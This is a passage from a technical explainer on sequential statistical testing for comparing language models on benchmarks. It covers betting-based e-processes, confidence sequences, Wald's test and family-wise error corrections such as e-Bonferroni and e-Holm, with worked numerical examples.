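The 80% saving in the paper's abstract is for estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points. It does not apply to deciding which of two models is better, because intervals that wide would often overlap for models a few points apart. The team's question is closest to the replacement test, which used 100 random pairs from the top 15 models and saved 37% on average.

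Stopping early saved the most examples when the comparison was easy to decide. Arviv and colleagues used a sequential test to compare 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models and found a significant difference in 76% of them. For the rest, testing ran to the end of the benchmark without a conclusion, unless the evaluator agreed to treat models within 2 points of each other as equivalent. A fixed sample of 1,200 examples found a difference in only 55% of the pairs. But the sequential test could use up to twelve times as many examples, so its advantage came partly from having more data available.

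In another exercise, the researchers discarded models that scored below 60 points and estimated the rest to within 2 points. This removed 86 models early and used 30% of the full budget, compared with 50% without the cutoff.

These figures include no correction for the number of pairs, so each of the 20 comparisons per run in the ranking exercise had its own 5% error rate. For the team's ten candidates, Bonferroni's correction raises Pocock's five-look threshold from 2.122 to 2.986, which reduces the savings from stopping early.

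### When the plan changes

Arviv and colleagues remark that a user can in principle stop for any reason without losing the guarantee, but they also assume that the number of looks is fixed in advance. These statements are compatible only if "stop" means stopping at a planned look. The boundary limits the chance of passing at any of the planned looks, so skipping the later ones cannot raise that chance. If the team runs out of money after the third look, the guarantee still holds for every candidate that has passed by then. But the team may not add looks between the planned ones, continue beyond the last, or declare a candidate below the threshold better just because testing has ended.

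Suppose A narrowly fails at the fifth Pocock look, and the team habitually responds to such results by running another 1,375 items, with five more looks at the same threshold. A plan with ten looks needs a threshold of 3.117. Keeping the threshold at 2.986 raises the maximum chance of error for each tied candidate from 0.5% to about 0.7%, and the limit on the FWER from 5% to about 7%. One extension does limited harm, but if the team is always willing to extend again, the procedure no longer limits the FWER.

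A spending function does not solve this problem. It lets the team choose looks as it goes, but according to the Washington slides, only if their number and timing do not depend on the results. The team may look early because the computers were free, but not because A had nearly passed. The function also uses all of alpha by the planned end, leaving none for an extension.

Extra candidates cause a similar problem. An eleventh candidate tested at 0.5% raises the limit on the FWER to 5.5%. Greenstreet and colleagues can add candidates later only because they planned for them from the start.

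Clinical trial statisticians can make unplanned changes safely by using an adaptive design. Before changing the plan, they calculate the conditional error, which is the probability that a tied candidate with the same results so far would pass under the original plan. They may then replace the rest of the plan with any other whose chance of a false positive is no higher than the conditional error.

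For example, suppose the team planned a single look at 1,156 items with a threshold of 2.576, and a candidate's z is 2.0 after 578 items. A tied candidate with that z would have about a 5% chance of passing at the end. The team may therefore discard the old plan, choose any number of new items, and test the candidate on those items alone at the 5% level. The candidate's error allowance has risen from 0.5% to about 5% because it has done well so far. If its z had been 0, the allowance would have fallen to about 0.01%.

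That factor of ten is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. The conditional error averages 0.5% over all the results a tied candidate could have had at the halfway point, so the conditional error divided by 0.5% averages one. The second factor is 20 if the candidate then passes the new test at the 5% level, and zero if it fails. With a pass, the product is 200, which is 1 divided by the original alpha of 0.005.

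Brannath and Fischer (2026) prove in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that this correspondence is general. Every adaptive design of this kind is equivalent to a test that multiplies successive e-values and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/alpha. Conversely, every such e-value test is equivalent to an adaptive design, possibly with an unlimited number of stages.

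An adaptive design usually ends with a product of either zero or 1/alpha. This uses the whole allowed error rate and gives the test more power, but if the test fails, later evidence can't raise the product above zero. Tests designed around e-values usually end with something in between, such as 30 when the threshold is 200, and the team can multiply in further evidence later. Brannath and Fischer show that this flexibility makes the test conservative, with a true error rate below alpha. When the distribution of results under the null hypothesis is known, they can turn an e-value test into a more powerful adaptive design. E-values also work in some problems where that distribution is too complicated to calculate.

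## Evidence for one candidate that can be checked after every item

The adaptive design in the previous section multiplied two e-values, one for each half of the test. The team can also divide the test into smaller stages, down to single items, and multiply one e-value per item. It can then measure the evidence so far after every item, without planning in advance when to check.

### A bet on every item

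The simplest way to build such a measure is as an imaginary bet. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each item, stakes a share of it on the candidate. This share is the betting fraction, λ, which lies between 0 and 1. If only the candidate is right, the bettor gains the stake. If only the reference model is right, the bettor loses it. If both models are right or both are wrong, nothing changes. With D for the paired difference, the rule is

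new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × D).

The table follows two bettors through the same ten items, with betting fractions of 0.2 and 0.5.

| Item | Which model is right | D | Wealth, λ = 0.2 | Wealth, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Candidate only | +1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Neither | 0 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Reference only | −1 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Both | 0 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
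| 6 | Candidate only | +1 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 7 | Both | 0 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 8 | Both | 0 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 9 | Candidate only | +1 | 1.38 | 1.69 |
| 10 | Neither | 0 | 1.38 | 1.69 |

If a bettor always stakes the same fraction of their wealth, the order of the items doesn't affect their final wealth. Three wins and one loss, in any order, multiply the cautious bettor's wealth by 1.2³ × 0.8 ≈ 1.38. One win and one loss reduce the cautious bettor's wealth by 4% and the bolder bettor's by 25%.

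The formula also works for graded scores. If the candidate scores 0.7 on an item and the reference model scores 0.4, D is 0.3 and the cautious bettor's wealth rises by 6%. The bet uses the size of each win, which McNemar's test ignores, and it doesn't need the normal approximation that the z-test relies on.

### Why a false winner is unlikely at any look

The bettor's expected wealth after each item is the wealth before it multiplied by 1 + λ(p − q), where p and q are the shares of items that only the candidate and only the reference model get right. Under the null hypothesis, p − q is zero or negative, so wealth cannot grow in expectation. This is true at every item, whatever happened before, so the expected wealth after any number of items is at most 1.

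Choosing when to stop doesn't help the bettor either, because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to define an e-process as a nonnegative measure whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every possibility that the null hypothesis allows.

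Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, under the null hypothesis, an e-process has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. This result is called Ville's inequality. To prove it for α = 1/20, suppose the bettor plans to stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, or after n items if it never does. Expected wealth at that moment is at most 1. The bettor has at least 20 in the runs that reach 20 and at least zero in the others. Therefore 20 times the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1, so the probability is at most 1/20. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the bound also holds for testing without a time limit.

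With a single candidate, the team therefore declares it better once its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 0.05. Ten candidates need a higher threshold, which the next section derives. The team may check the wealth after every item, after every hundred, or whenever it likes, because checking less often cannot increase the chance of wrongly declaring the candidate better.

The chance of a false winner is slightly below alpha because wealth usually overshoots 20 instead of landing exactly on it. With a fraction of 0.2, a win takes wealth from just under 20 to at most 24, so a tied candidate's chance of ever passing is between 1/24 and 1/20, or 4.2% to 5%. If the bettor stakes everything, each win doubles their wealth and the first loss bankrupts them. They pass 20 only by winning the first five bets, which takes their wealth to 32, so a tied candidate passes with probability 1/32. This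 is the first rule in the coin-toss example, which declared a candidate better if it won the first five discordant items.

Checking after every item is safe here because a tied candidate's wealth tends to shrink. With 20% discordant items and a fraction of 0.2, it typically falls to about 0.02 after 1,000 items. Its average stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs have very high wealth. A typical tied candidate's wealth would then have to grow more than a thousandfold for the candidate to be declared better. Repeated z-tests produce too many false positives because a tied candidate's z does not shrink in this way.

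ZayxShawn tried the betting rule on small language models that revise their own instructions. In each run, the program tested one planted improvement and many edits of uncertain value on 40 mathematics problems. The usual practice of keeping any edit that raised the score accepted three or more edits per run on average, and 30% to 42% of these brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. The betting rule accepted only the planted improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. A paired test with a fixed sample size was equally accurate in this experiment, where the improvement was large, but the betting rule had the advantage of not requiring anyone to choose the sample size.

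### How much to stake

The guarantee holds for any betting fraction, but the fraction strongly affects power. Although staking everything maximizes a good candidate's expected wealth, it is a poor strategy because one loss permanently reduces that wealth to zero. Candidate A, which wins 60% of its discordant items, has a 92% chance of losing at least one of the first five.

Wealth is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the average change in the logarithm determines how fast wealth grows in the long run. For right-or-wrong scores, this growth rate per item is

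g(λ) = p ln(1 + λ) + q ln(1 − λ).

Setting its derivative to zero gives p/(1 + λ) = q/(1 − λ), and therefore

λ = (p − q) / (p + q).

The best fraction is the candidate's advantage divided by its share of discordant items. In 1956, John Kelly proposed maximizing logarithmic growth. According to Ramdas and colleagues, Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that this strategy also minimizes the expected time to reach a very high threshold.

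For candidate A, the best fraction is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, and the growth rate is 0.15 × ln 1.2 + 0.10 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0050 per item. Since ln 20 is 2.996, A needs about 595 items on average to reach the threshold. For candidate B, the best fraction is 0.15/0.35 = 0.43, the growth rate is 0.033 per item, and the average is about 90 items. These averages ignore the final jump past 20, which can add as many as 36 items for A and 11 for B.

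Both figures are close to the 612 and 90 items that the team needed for a single uncorrected test with 80% power, but those were fixed sample sizes, whereas these are averages of stopping times that vary widely. By a normal approximation, about half of A's runs finish within 470 items, and about one in ten takes more than 1,200.

In the imagined run of 1,000 items from the section on fixed samples, a fraction of 0.2 gives A, with 143 wins and 103 losses, a wealth of 22, just over the threshold for one candidate. Tied candidate C, with 118 wins and 86 losses, reaches a wealth of 10, and would have reached only about 12 with the best constant fraction chosen in hindsight. C's lead passed the uncorrected test at a single planned look, but it is too small for a test that allows a look after every item.

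Staking too little slows growth, while staking too much can reverse it. The table shows how the fraction staked affects the average number of items needed to reach 20, again ignoring the final jump.

| Betting fraction | Items for A | Items for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2,160 | 690 |
| 0.06 | 1,170 | 360 |
| 0.12 | 710 | 190 |
| 0.20 (best for A) | 595 | 130 |
| 0.25 | 640 | 110 |
| 0.43 (best for B) | wealth shrinks | 90 |
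| 0.50 | wealth shrinks | 93 |

Khosravi and Huo point out that growth becomes negative at about twice the best fraction. For A, this happens at 0.39. With ZayxShawn's default fraction of 0.5, wealth grows in the long run only if a candidate wins more than 63% of its discordant items, which B does but A doesn't. At that fraction, A would have slightly less than an even chance of being declared better, even if testing never ended.

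### When the advantage is unknown

The team would need to know p and q to calculate the best fraction, and if it knew them it would have no reason to test. One solution is to divide the starting wealth equally among several bettors with different fractions and use their average wealth as the evidence. The average of several e-processes for the same null hypothesis is also an e-process, even when they use the same items. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the analyst must choose the weights before seeing the data. Picking the richest bettor afterwards would invalidate the guarantee.

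Khosravi and Huo use five fractions by default: 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5. The combined wealth is the average across the five bettors, so it is always at least a fifth of the richest bettor's wealth. Not knowing the best of these fractions therefore reduces the combined wealth by at most a factor of five. If every bettor's wealth grew at its average rate, the combined wealth would reach 20 after about 845 items for A and 127 for B, compared with 595 and 90 for the best fractions. Averaging also adapts to the candidate, because successful bettors come to hold most of the combined wealth and the overall stake moves towards their fractions.

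Such a grid can miss small advantages. If the candidate's advantage is less than about 1.5% of its share of discordant items, even the most cautious of the five bettors tends to lose money, and the team may never declare the candidate better. If 25% of items are discordant, this limit is about 0.4 percentage points. A team that wants to detect smaller advantages can add smaller fractions to the grid before testing starts.

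The other solution is to learn the fraction from past items. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes several methods of this kind. One chooses, before each item, the fraction that would have produced the fastest growth so far. For right-or-wrong scores, this fraction is wins minus losses, divided by wins plus losses. After the ten items in the first table, with three wins and one loss, the next fraction would be 0.5.

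Without a limit, this method would stake everything after a single win and could lose it all on the next discordant item. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore limit the stake, with one half or three quarters of the maximum as reasonable defaults. Another option is to smooth the estimate, for example by adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so that the fraction after a first win is one third. The fraction also must not fall below zero. A negative fraction is a bet against the candidate. It would make money if the candidate were worse than the reference model, and the team could then declare the worse candidate better.

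The team can use everything it has seen, including the other candidates' results, to set the fraction, as long as it does so before seeing the next result. Each bet is then still fair or unfavorable when the null hypothesis is true. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* uses the same principle in a 2026 method that sorts models by comparing two at a time.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that if an analyst knows only the scores' range, every fair game against the hypothesis that the scores have a particular mean uses this kind of bet. The games differ only in how the bettor chooses the fraction.

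### A running estimate of the advantage

The bets so far show whether a candidate is better, but the team may also want to know by how much. It can set up a separate game for every possible advantage m and multiply wealth in each by

1 + λ(D − m).

If m is the true advantage, this game is fair. If the true advantage is larger than m, a bettor who bets a small positive fraction tends to make money. The team rules out every value of m for which the bettor's money has reached 1/α. The values that remain after each item form a range, and the series of ranges is called a confidence sequence. With probability at least 1 − α, every range in the sequence contains the true advantage, because the team excludes the true value only if the bettor's money reaches 1/α in a fair game, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to at most α.

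To get both a lower and an upper limit, the bettor in each game can stake half the starting wealth on a larger advantage and half on a smaller one. A team interested only in better candidates needs just the lower limit. If the team uses the same bets to compute this limit and to decide whether the candidate is better, the limit rises above zero exactly when the team may declare the candidate better.

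In the imagined run, candidate B has 250 wins and 100 losses. With a fraction of 0.135, which suits a test of about this length, the games rule out every advantage below about 10.5 points. An ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit would be 12.0 points, but it would be valid only if the team had planned to check the results just once, at item 1,000.

Older methods for bounded scores often gave much wider ranges because they allowed for the largest possible variance, while the betting method adapts to the variance in the data. *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas* (2023), part of the published discussion of the method, reports that it beat the best known bounds, sometimes by a wide margin, even when the sample size was fixed in advance.

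Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply confidence sequences to a single model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative, and ask those more often. Choosing questions purely at random sometimes worked better. One reason is that when some questions are very unlikely to be chosen, the bettor must bet less to avoid negative wealth, so evidence grows more slowly.

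The same games can test whether a candidate beats the reference by a required margin. For a margin of two points, the team uses the game for m = 0.02 and declares the candidate better by more than two points once wealth reaches 20. A tie on an item now slightly reduces the bettor's wealth, because a candidate with the required advantage should do better than tie on average. With the best fraction for this game, A needs about 1,650 items instead of 595, since only three points of its five-point advantage exceed the margin. B needs about 120 instead of 90.

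### A benchmark that runs out

The plain bet assumes an unlimited supply of similar items. If the true scores are instead the models' averages over a fixed benchmark, each item the team uses changes the set that remains. Suppose the models answer a benchmark's 1,500 items in random order, and A leads by 40 points after 1,000. If A were no better on the whole benchmark, it would have to lose the remaining 500 items by at least 40 points, an average of at least 0.08 per item.

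Khosravi and Huo adjust the bet for this with an offset b, using the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas for sampling without replacement. The offset is the highest average difference that the null hypothesis allows on the remaining items:

b = −(candidate's lead so far) / (number of items left).

The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by

1 + λ(D − b) / (1 + b).

In the example, b is −0.08. With a fraction of 0.2, a win now raises wealth by 23% instead of 20%, and a loss still reduces it by 20%. Even a tie raises wealth by 1.7%, because under the null hypothesis A would lose more often than it wins.

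The offset works in the other direction when a candidate is behind. If the candidate trails by 20 items with 100 left, it could win the rest by an average of 0.2 and still only tie on the whole benchmark. The plain bet could therefore be profitable even when the null hypothesis is true, so the offset is necessary for the guarantee as well as useful for power. In this example the offset is +0.2, so the bettor loses money on ties and gains less from wins.

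Near the end of a benchmark, a lead can exceed the number of items left. The null hypothesis is then certainly false, and wealth should rise very quickly. Khosravi and Huo keep the offset at −0.99 or above to avoid dividing by zero. With an offset of −0.99 and a fraction of 0.2, one tie multiplies wealth by about 21.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The bet descends from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific hypotheses by dividing the probability of the results under the first by their probability under the second. Suppose the first is that the candidate wins 60% of the discordant items, as A does, and the second is that it wins 50%. Each win multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each loss by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the same multipliers as in the bet with a fraction of 0.2.

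Wald's test differs in when testing stops. It has a lower threshold as well as an upper one, and both depend on error rates that the analyst sets in advance. For a 5% chance of a false winner and a 20% chance of missing a candidate like A, the usual approximate thresholds are 16 and 0.21. The team stops and declares the candidate better if the likelihood ratio rises to 16, or stops and accepts that it is no better if the ratio falls to 0.21.

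The upper threshold can be 16 instead of 20 because testing stops for candidates that fall to 0.21, including some tied ones that would later have recovered and passed by luck. If we ignore the final jump, the test takes about 380 items on average for A and about 330 for a tied candidate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

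To get these savings, the team must specify the advantage it wants to detect and stop at either threshold. If it kept testing after the ratio fell to 0.21, the chance of a false winner could rise to 1/16, or 6.25%. The 20% limit on missed candidates applies only to those at least as good as the specified alternative. A candidate that wins 55% of its discordant items is better than the reference model, but this test would judge it no better almost two-thirds of the time.

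The bet requires neither a second error rate nor a stopping rule. The betting fraction is in effect a guess about the candidate's advantage, but a bad guess reduces only the test's power, and the team can revise it as results arrive. The bet also doesn't require a formula for the probability of each result, which Wald's test would require for graded scores. Ramdas and colleagues compare such open-ended tests to the "power-one" tests that Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins published in 1968, which can continue until they reject the null hypothesis.

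### Why low wealth does not show that two models are equal

Wald's test can end with the conclusion that a candidate is no better than the reference model. The bet cannot support that conclusion, because Ville's inequality limits how often a tied candidate reaches 20 but not how often a better candidate fails to reach it.

Low wealth can have several causes. The test may still be too short, since A's wealth is below its starting value of 1 about 30% of the time after 100 items, even with the best fraction. The fraction may also be wrong for the candidate. Although A is five points better than the reference model, its wealth would typically fall to about 0.0002 after 1,000 items with a fraction of 0.5. Wealth also falls when the candidate is worse than the reference, so low wealth isn't enough to tell whether the candidate is worse or the two are tied.

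In ZayxShawn's experiments, the program kept the existing instructions if the test items ran out before the betting rule's wealth reached 20. This default is sensible when a change needs evidence, but it sometimes loses a real improvement. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement worth about 18 points of accuracy, the betting rule gained 14 points on average. Keeping every edit that raised the score gained the full 18, but 17% of the edits kept this way were harmful.

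To show that a candidate is not worth adopting, the team tests the null hypothesis that it is at least two points better than the reference model, and bets that it does worse than that. If the team's wealth reaches 20, it may conclude that any advantage is smaller than two points. For one of the tied candidates, reaching 20 takes about 3,000 items on average with the best betting fraction, five times as many as it takes to show that A is better. The upper limit of a confidence sequence gives the same kind of evidence for every margin at once.

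## Bounding the chance of any false winner among many candidates

With ten candidates, the team places ten bets on every item, one per candidate. A threshold of 20 for each bet would limit the chance of any false winner (the family-wise error rate, or FWER) only to 40%, so the team applies Bonferroni's correction, which allows each candidate at most a 0.5% chance of a false win. By Ville's inequality, a tied candidate's wealth has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, so the team raises the threshold from 20 to 200.

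This rule, e-Bonferroni, is to declare one of K candidates better than the reference model once its e-process reaches K/α. Like the Bonferroni correction for a single look, it is valid however the candidates' results depend on each other. Each candidate's error allowance of α/K covers every possible look, so the same threshold corrects for both the number of candidates and repeated looks.

### The cost of more candidates

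A threshold ten times as high does not require ten times as many items, because a good candidate's wealth grows exponentially. With a growth rate of g per item, the average number of items needed is about

ln(K/α) / g.

With the best betting fractions, g is 0.0050 for candidate A and 0.033 for candidate B. The table again leaves out the final jump past the threshold.

| Candidates | Threshold | Items for A | Items for B |
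|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 595 | 90 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,050 | 160 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,510 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,970 | 300 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 460 items for A and 70 for B. Doubling the number adds about 140 for A and 20 for B.

The team doesn't know the best fractions. If it averages over the five default fractions instead, A needs about 1,370 items and B about 205.

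In the imagined run of 1,000 items, B's wealth is in the trillions, which is enough to declare B better than the reference model under e-Bonferroni. A's wealth of 22 is now far too low to declare A better.

### Averaging evidence across candidates

The team may also want to know whether any of the ten candidates beats the reference model. The null hypothesis is then that none does. Under this hypothesis, each candidate's wealth has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. The average of the ten wealths does too, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are related. The average is therefore an e-process, and under the null hypothesis it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the team can conclude that at least one candidate is better than the reference model.

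An average of 20 across ten candidates means a total of 200. One candidate can supply nearly all of that total, as B usually would after about 160 items. Several weaker candidates can also reach it together. Ten candidates as good as A would typically do so within about 600 items, long before most of them reached 200 individually.

Multiplying the ten wealths would make the evidence grow much faster, but the product of two e-values is guaranteed to be an e-value only under further conditions, such as independence. The team's candidates share their items and the reference model. In the earlier example of tied models that are right on 70% of items, the paired differences of two candidates have a covariance of 0.10. With a betting fraction of 0.2, the expected product of their wealths grows at each item by a factor of

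1 + 0.2² × 0.10 = 1.004.

After 1,000 items it is about 54, although neither candidate is better than the reference.

The problem is worse for more similar candidates. If two candidates are copies of the same model, the product of their wealths is the square of either one, so it passes 20 when each passes about 4.5. For tied candidates with this fraction, that eventually happens about 20% of the time. Averaging two copies does no harm, since the average equals the wealth of either. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang showed in 2021 that the plain average is essentially the best symmetric way to combine e-values when their dependence is unknown.

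*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) corrects for three comparisons by averaging their e-values. The study measured how accurately language models settle disagreements between two earlier stages of a pipeline, under three conditions. For each model setting, it compared the conditions in pairs and counted a difference only if that difference's e-value and the average of the three e-values both reached 20.

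This is enough for three conditions because exactly two of the null hypotheses can never be true: if accuracy is equal in two of the three pairs, it must be equal in the third. But exactly two can be true when three candidates are each compared with a reference model. Suppose one candidate is much better than the reference and the other two are tied with it. The better candidate's wealth soon raises the average above 20. After that, a tied candidate's null hypothesis is wrongly rejected if its own wealth reaches 20, and the FWER can approach 10%.

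### Closed testing and e-Holm

Closed testing, which Ruth Marcus, Eric Peritz and K. Ruben Gabriel introduced in 1976, also covers the cases in between. For every combination of candidates, the team tests the hypothesis that no candidate in it is better than the reference. The team declares a candidate better only after rejecting the hypothesis for every combination that contains it. Ten candidates form 1,023 combinations, and each candidate belongs to 512 of them.

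The 1,023 tests need no further correction, because only one of them matters for the error rate. The eight tied candidates form one of the combinations, and its hypothesis is true. To declare any of the eight better than the reference, the team would have to reject that hypothesis, which happens with probability at most 5%. The team doesn't need to know which combination contains exactly the tied candidates, because it tests every combination.

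*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) studies closed testing in which each combination of candidates has its own e-value. If that e-value is the average wealth of the candidates in the combination, the procedure is e-Holm, which Vovk and Wang proposed in 2021. Suppose three candidates have e-values of 50, 12 and 1, and alpha is 0.05. The team rejects a combination if its average is at least 20.

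| Combination | Average e-value | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | Yes |
| Second | 12 | No |
| Third | 1 | No |
| First and second | 31 | Yes |
| First and third | 25.5 | Yes |
| Second and third | 6.5 | No |
| All three | 21 | Yes |

The team rejects all four combinations that contain the first candidate, so it declares that candidate better. Neither of the other two passes the test on its own, so the team doesn't declare either of them better. With e-Bonferroni, the threshold would be 3/0.05 = 60, and the team would declare no candidate better.

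It isn't necessary to check every combination one by one. For a given candidate, the hardest combination to reject is the one that adds every candidate whose e-value is below 20, since these pull the average down. The candidate has to make up for all their shortfalls. Hartog and Lei prove that e-Holm declares a candidate better exactly when its e-value is at least

1/α + the sum of (1/α − e) over all candidates whose e-value e is below 1/α.

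In the example, the threshold is 20 + (20 − 12) + (20 − 1) = 47. If the first candidate's e-value were 47, the average of all three e-values would be exactly 20.

E-Holm declares every candidate that e-Bonferroni does, because a single e-value of K/α brings the average of any combination that includes it up to at least 1/α. How many more candidates it can declare depends on how many have strong evidence. In one of Hartog and Lei's examples, there are ten hypotheses and each e-value is either 100 or 0. With α = 0.05, e-Bonferroni requires an e-value of 200, so it never declares anything. If six of the e-values are 100, the e-Holm threshold is 20 + 4 × 20 = 100, so e-Holm declares all six.

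With only two better candidates, the team gains much less. Once A and B are both above 20 and the tied candidates' wealth has shrunk to almost nothing, the threshold is about 180 instead of 200, so A needs about 20 fewer items. In the imagined run, candidate C's wealth of 10 lowers the threshold a little further, to between 155 and 170, but A's wealth of 22 is still far below it. If nine of the ten candidates were better and eight of them had already passed 20, the ninth would need a wealth of only about 40, which a candidate like A reaches after about 730 items on average.

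Hartog and Lei caution that these gains concern e-values. When the sample size is fixed and the data are well understood, ordinary p-values can be so much more powerful than e-values that combining the e-values more efficiently doesn't make up the difference.

#### Looking at different times

The argument for closed testing relies on a single e-process, the average wealth of the candidates that are truly no better than the reference model. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that this average ever reaches 20, so the team may check all the combinations after every item and permanently reject a combination the first time its average reaches 20. The team therefore never has to withdraw a declared winner.

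However, the team cannot validly average the highest wealth each candidate has ever reached, because these peaks come at different times and the expected value of a peak is above 1. Hartog and Lei show that averaging the peaks raises the FWER only slightly above 5% if the e-processes are independent, but the team's are not.

#### Unequal shares and other levels

The ten candidates can have unequal shares of alpha. Hartog and Lei also cover weighted averages, with weights that the team chooses before testing. If the team expects one candidate to be the best, it can give that candidate half of alpha and divide the rest equally among the other nine. Weighted e-Bonferroni then sets a threshold of 40 for the favoured candidate and 360 for each of the others. A would need about 730 items if it were the favourite and about 1,170 if it were not, compared with 1,050 under equal shares.

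A candidate's adjusted e-value is the smallest average among the combinations that contain it. For the first candidate in the example, it is 21. The team can report this figure, and readers can compare it with 1/α, which is 20 for an alpha of 0.05 and 100 for an alpha of 0.01. Hartog and Lei prove a guarantee that holds even if alpha is chosen after seeing the results. If each run with a false winner counts as 1/α and every other run counts as zero, the average across runs is at most 1. Holm's procedure with ordinary p-values has no such guarantee in general.

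#### An earlier sequential version of Holm's procedure

Holm's idea also works with sequential tests that have a lower threshold, such as Wald's. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, run one such test for each hypothesis and relax the upper threshold after each rejection. In their example with three hypotheses, the upper thresholds for the log-likelihood ratio are 1.93, then 1.53, then 0.86. After seven observations in one run, the three log-likelihood ratios are 2.03, 2.03 and 1.22. The procedure rejects all three hypotheses at once, because 1.22 passes the third threshold, though it would not have passed the first.

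The lower thresholds relax in the same way when the procedure accepts null hypotheses. The procedure thus limits both the chance of any false winner and the chance of missing any better candidate, whatever the correlation between the tests. However, it has the same restrictions as Wald's test. E-Holm avoids these restrictions.

### Ranking all eleven models

A full ranking of the eleven models involves 110 null hypotheses instead of ten, so the e-Bonferroni threshold rises from 200 to 2,200. The team then needs about 1,530 items instead of 1,050 to show that candidate A beats the reference, and about 230 instead of 160 for B. These extra items are needed only because the ranking adds 100 comparisons that don't affect the team's decision.

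For teams that want a ranking, Khosravi and Huo apply closed testing to whole orderings of the models. Their rank confidence sequences start with every possible ordering, including those with ties. For each ordered pair of models, a bettor bets that the first is better than the second. After every item, the method takes each ordering and averages the wealth of the bettors whose claims would be false if that ordering were true. It permanently eliminates an ordering once this average reaches 20. The true ordering has at most a 5% chance of ever being eliminated, and as long as it remains, anything that holds in all the remaining orderings is true.

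These points of agreement determine a model's possible ranks. If three models are certainly better than a given model and two are certainly worse, its rank among eleven is between 4 and 9. In the team's example, nine models are tied for third. No amount of testing can confirm an exact tie, so the best possible result is that B is first, A is second, and each of the other nine is somewhere between third and eleventh.

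#### How logical links help

Testing orderings is more powerful than testing arbitrary combinations of pairs because many combinations are impossible. If X is no better than Y, and Y is no better than Z, then X cannot be better than Z. Three models have six ordered pairs, which form 63 combinations, but only 13 of these can be the exact set of true null hypotheses. Four models have 4,095 combinations, of which only 75 are possible.

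An example from Khosravi and Huo, rescaled to an alpha of 0.05, shows the benefit. It compares three models, X, Y and Z. The bet that X beats Z has a wealth of 120, the bet that X beats Y has 84, and the bet that Y beats Z has 10. The three opposite bets have zero. Can the team conclude that X is better than Y?

E-Bonferroni requires a wealth of 6/0.05 = 120, so 84 is too little. The e-Holm threshold is 20 + 10 + 3 × 20 = 90, which is also too high. Now consider the eight orderings in which X is not better than Y. In six of them, X is not better than Z either, so the bet with a wealth of 120 counts against them. None of them has more than six bets to average, so all six averages are at least 20. Only two orderings remain:

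| Ordering | Average wealth against it |
|---|---|
| Y best, then X, then Z | 84/3 = 28 |
| X and Y tied, Z last | 84/4 = 21 |

Both averages are above 20, so the team can reject every ordering in which X is not better than Y and conclude that X is better. E-Holm did not reach this conclusion because it also had to reject a combination that no ordering of three models can produce, in which X is better than Z while every other comparison shows no advantage.

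This extra power is not available for comparisons with one reference model, because whether B beats the reference does not determine whether A does. With ten candidates, any of the 1,023 non-empty subsets could be the set of models that are no better than the reference, and e-Holm has to limit the chance of a false winner in every case.

#### The gain in practice

In simulations with six models, testing orderings of the models detected about 7% more of the true differences than e-Bonferroni after 500 items, and at most 3% more by 4,000. The gain shrinks as testing continues because a lower threshold saves only a fixed number of items. The betting fraction mattered far more. With six models whose accuracies ranged from 50% to 60%, a fixed fraction of 0.25 detected 7 of the 15 true differences after 20,000 items, while averaging over five fractions detected 14.

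Checking every ordering is practical for up to about eight models, which have 545,835 orderings, but the team's eleven models have more than 1.6 billion. For larger sets, Khosravi and Huo search the orderings by integer programming, which took about eight seconds in total for a run with 20 models. They also offer a shortcut that counts indirect evidence. To show that X beats Y, it starts with the wealth of the bet that X beats Y. For each other model Z, it adds the smaller of the wealths for X beating Z and for Z beating Y, then compares the total with the e-Bonferroni threshold. In their experiments, the shortcut did hardly any better than e-Bonferroni.

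Even very large rankings are feasible because the threshold matters only through its logarithm. For the 395 models in the leaderboard data, the threshold is about 3.1 million, but its logarithm is only five times that of 20. Halfway through the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, the shortcut had established 86% of the 77,802 true differences. Most of the 395 models are far apart, however, and among the top twenty it had established only half of the true differences by that point. None of its conclusions was false in 300 runs across six benchmarks.

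### The overlap that Dunnett's test uses

Betting benefits from pairing, as the fixed-sample tests do. Khosravi and Huo varied the correlation between six models' scores while keeping their accuracies fixed. After half the items, their method had found 70% of the true differences when the scores were independent and 96% when the correlation was about 0.7. When all six models were tied, between 1.5% and 2% of runs contained a false statement, whatever the correlation.

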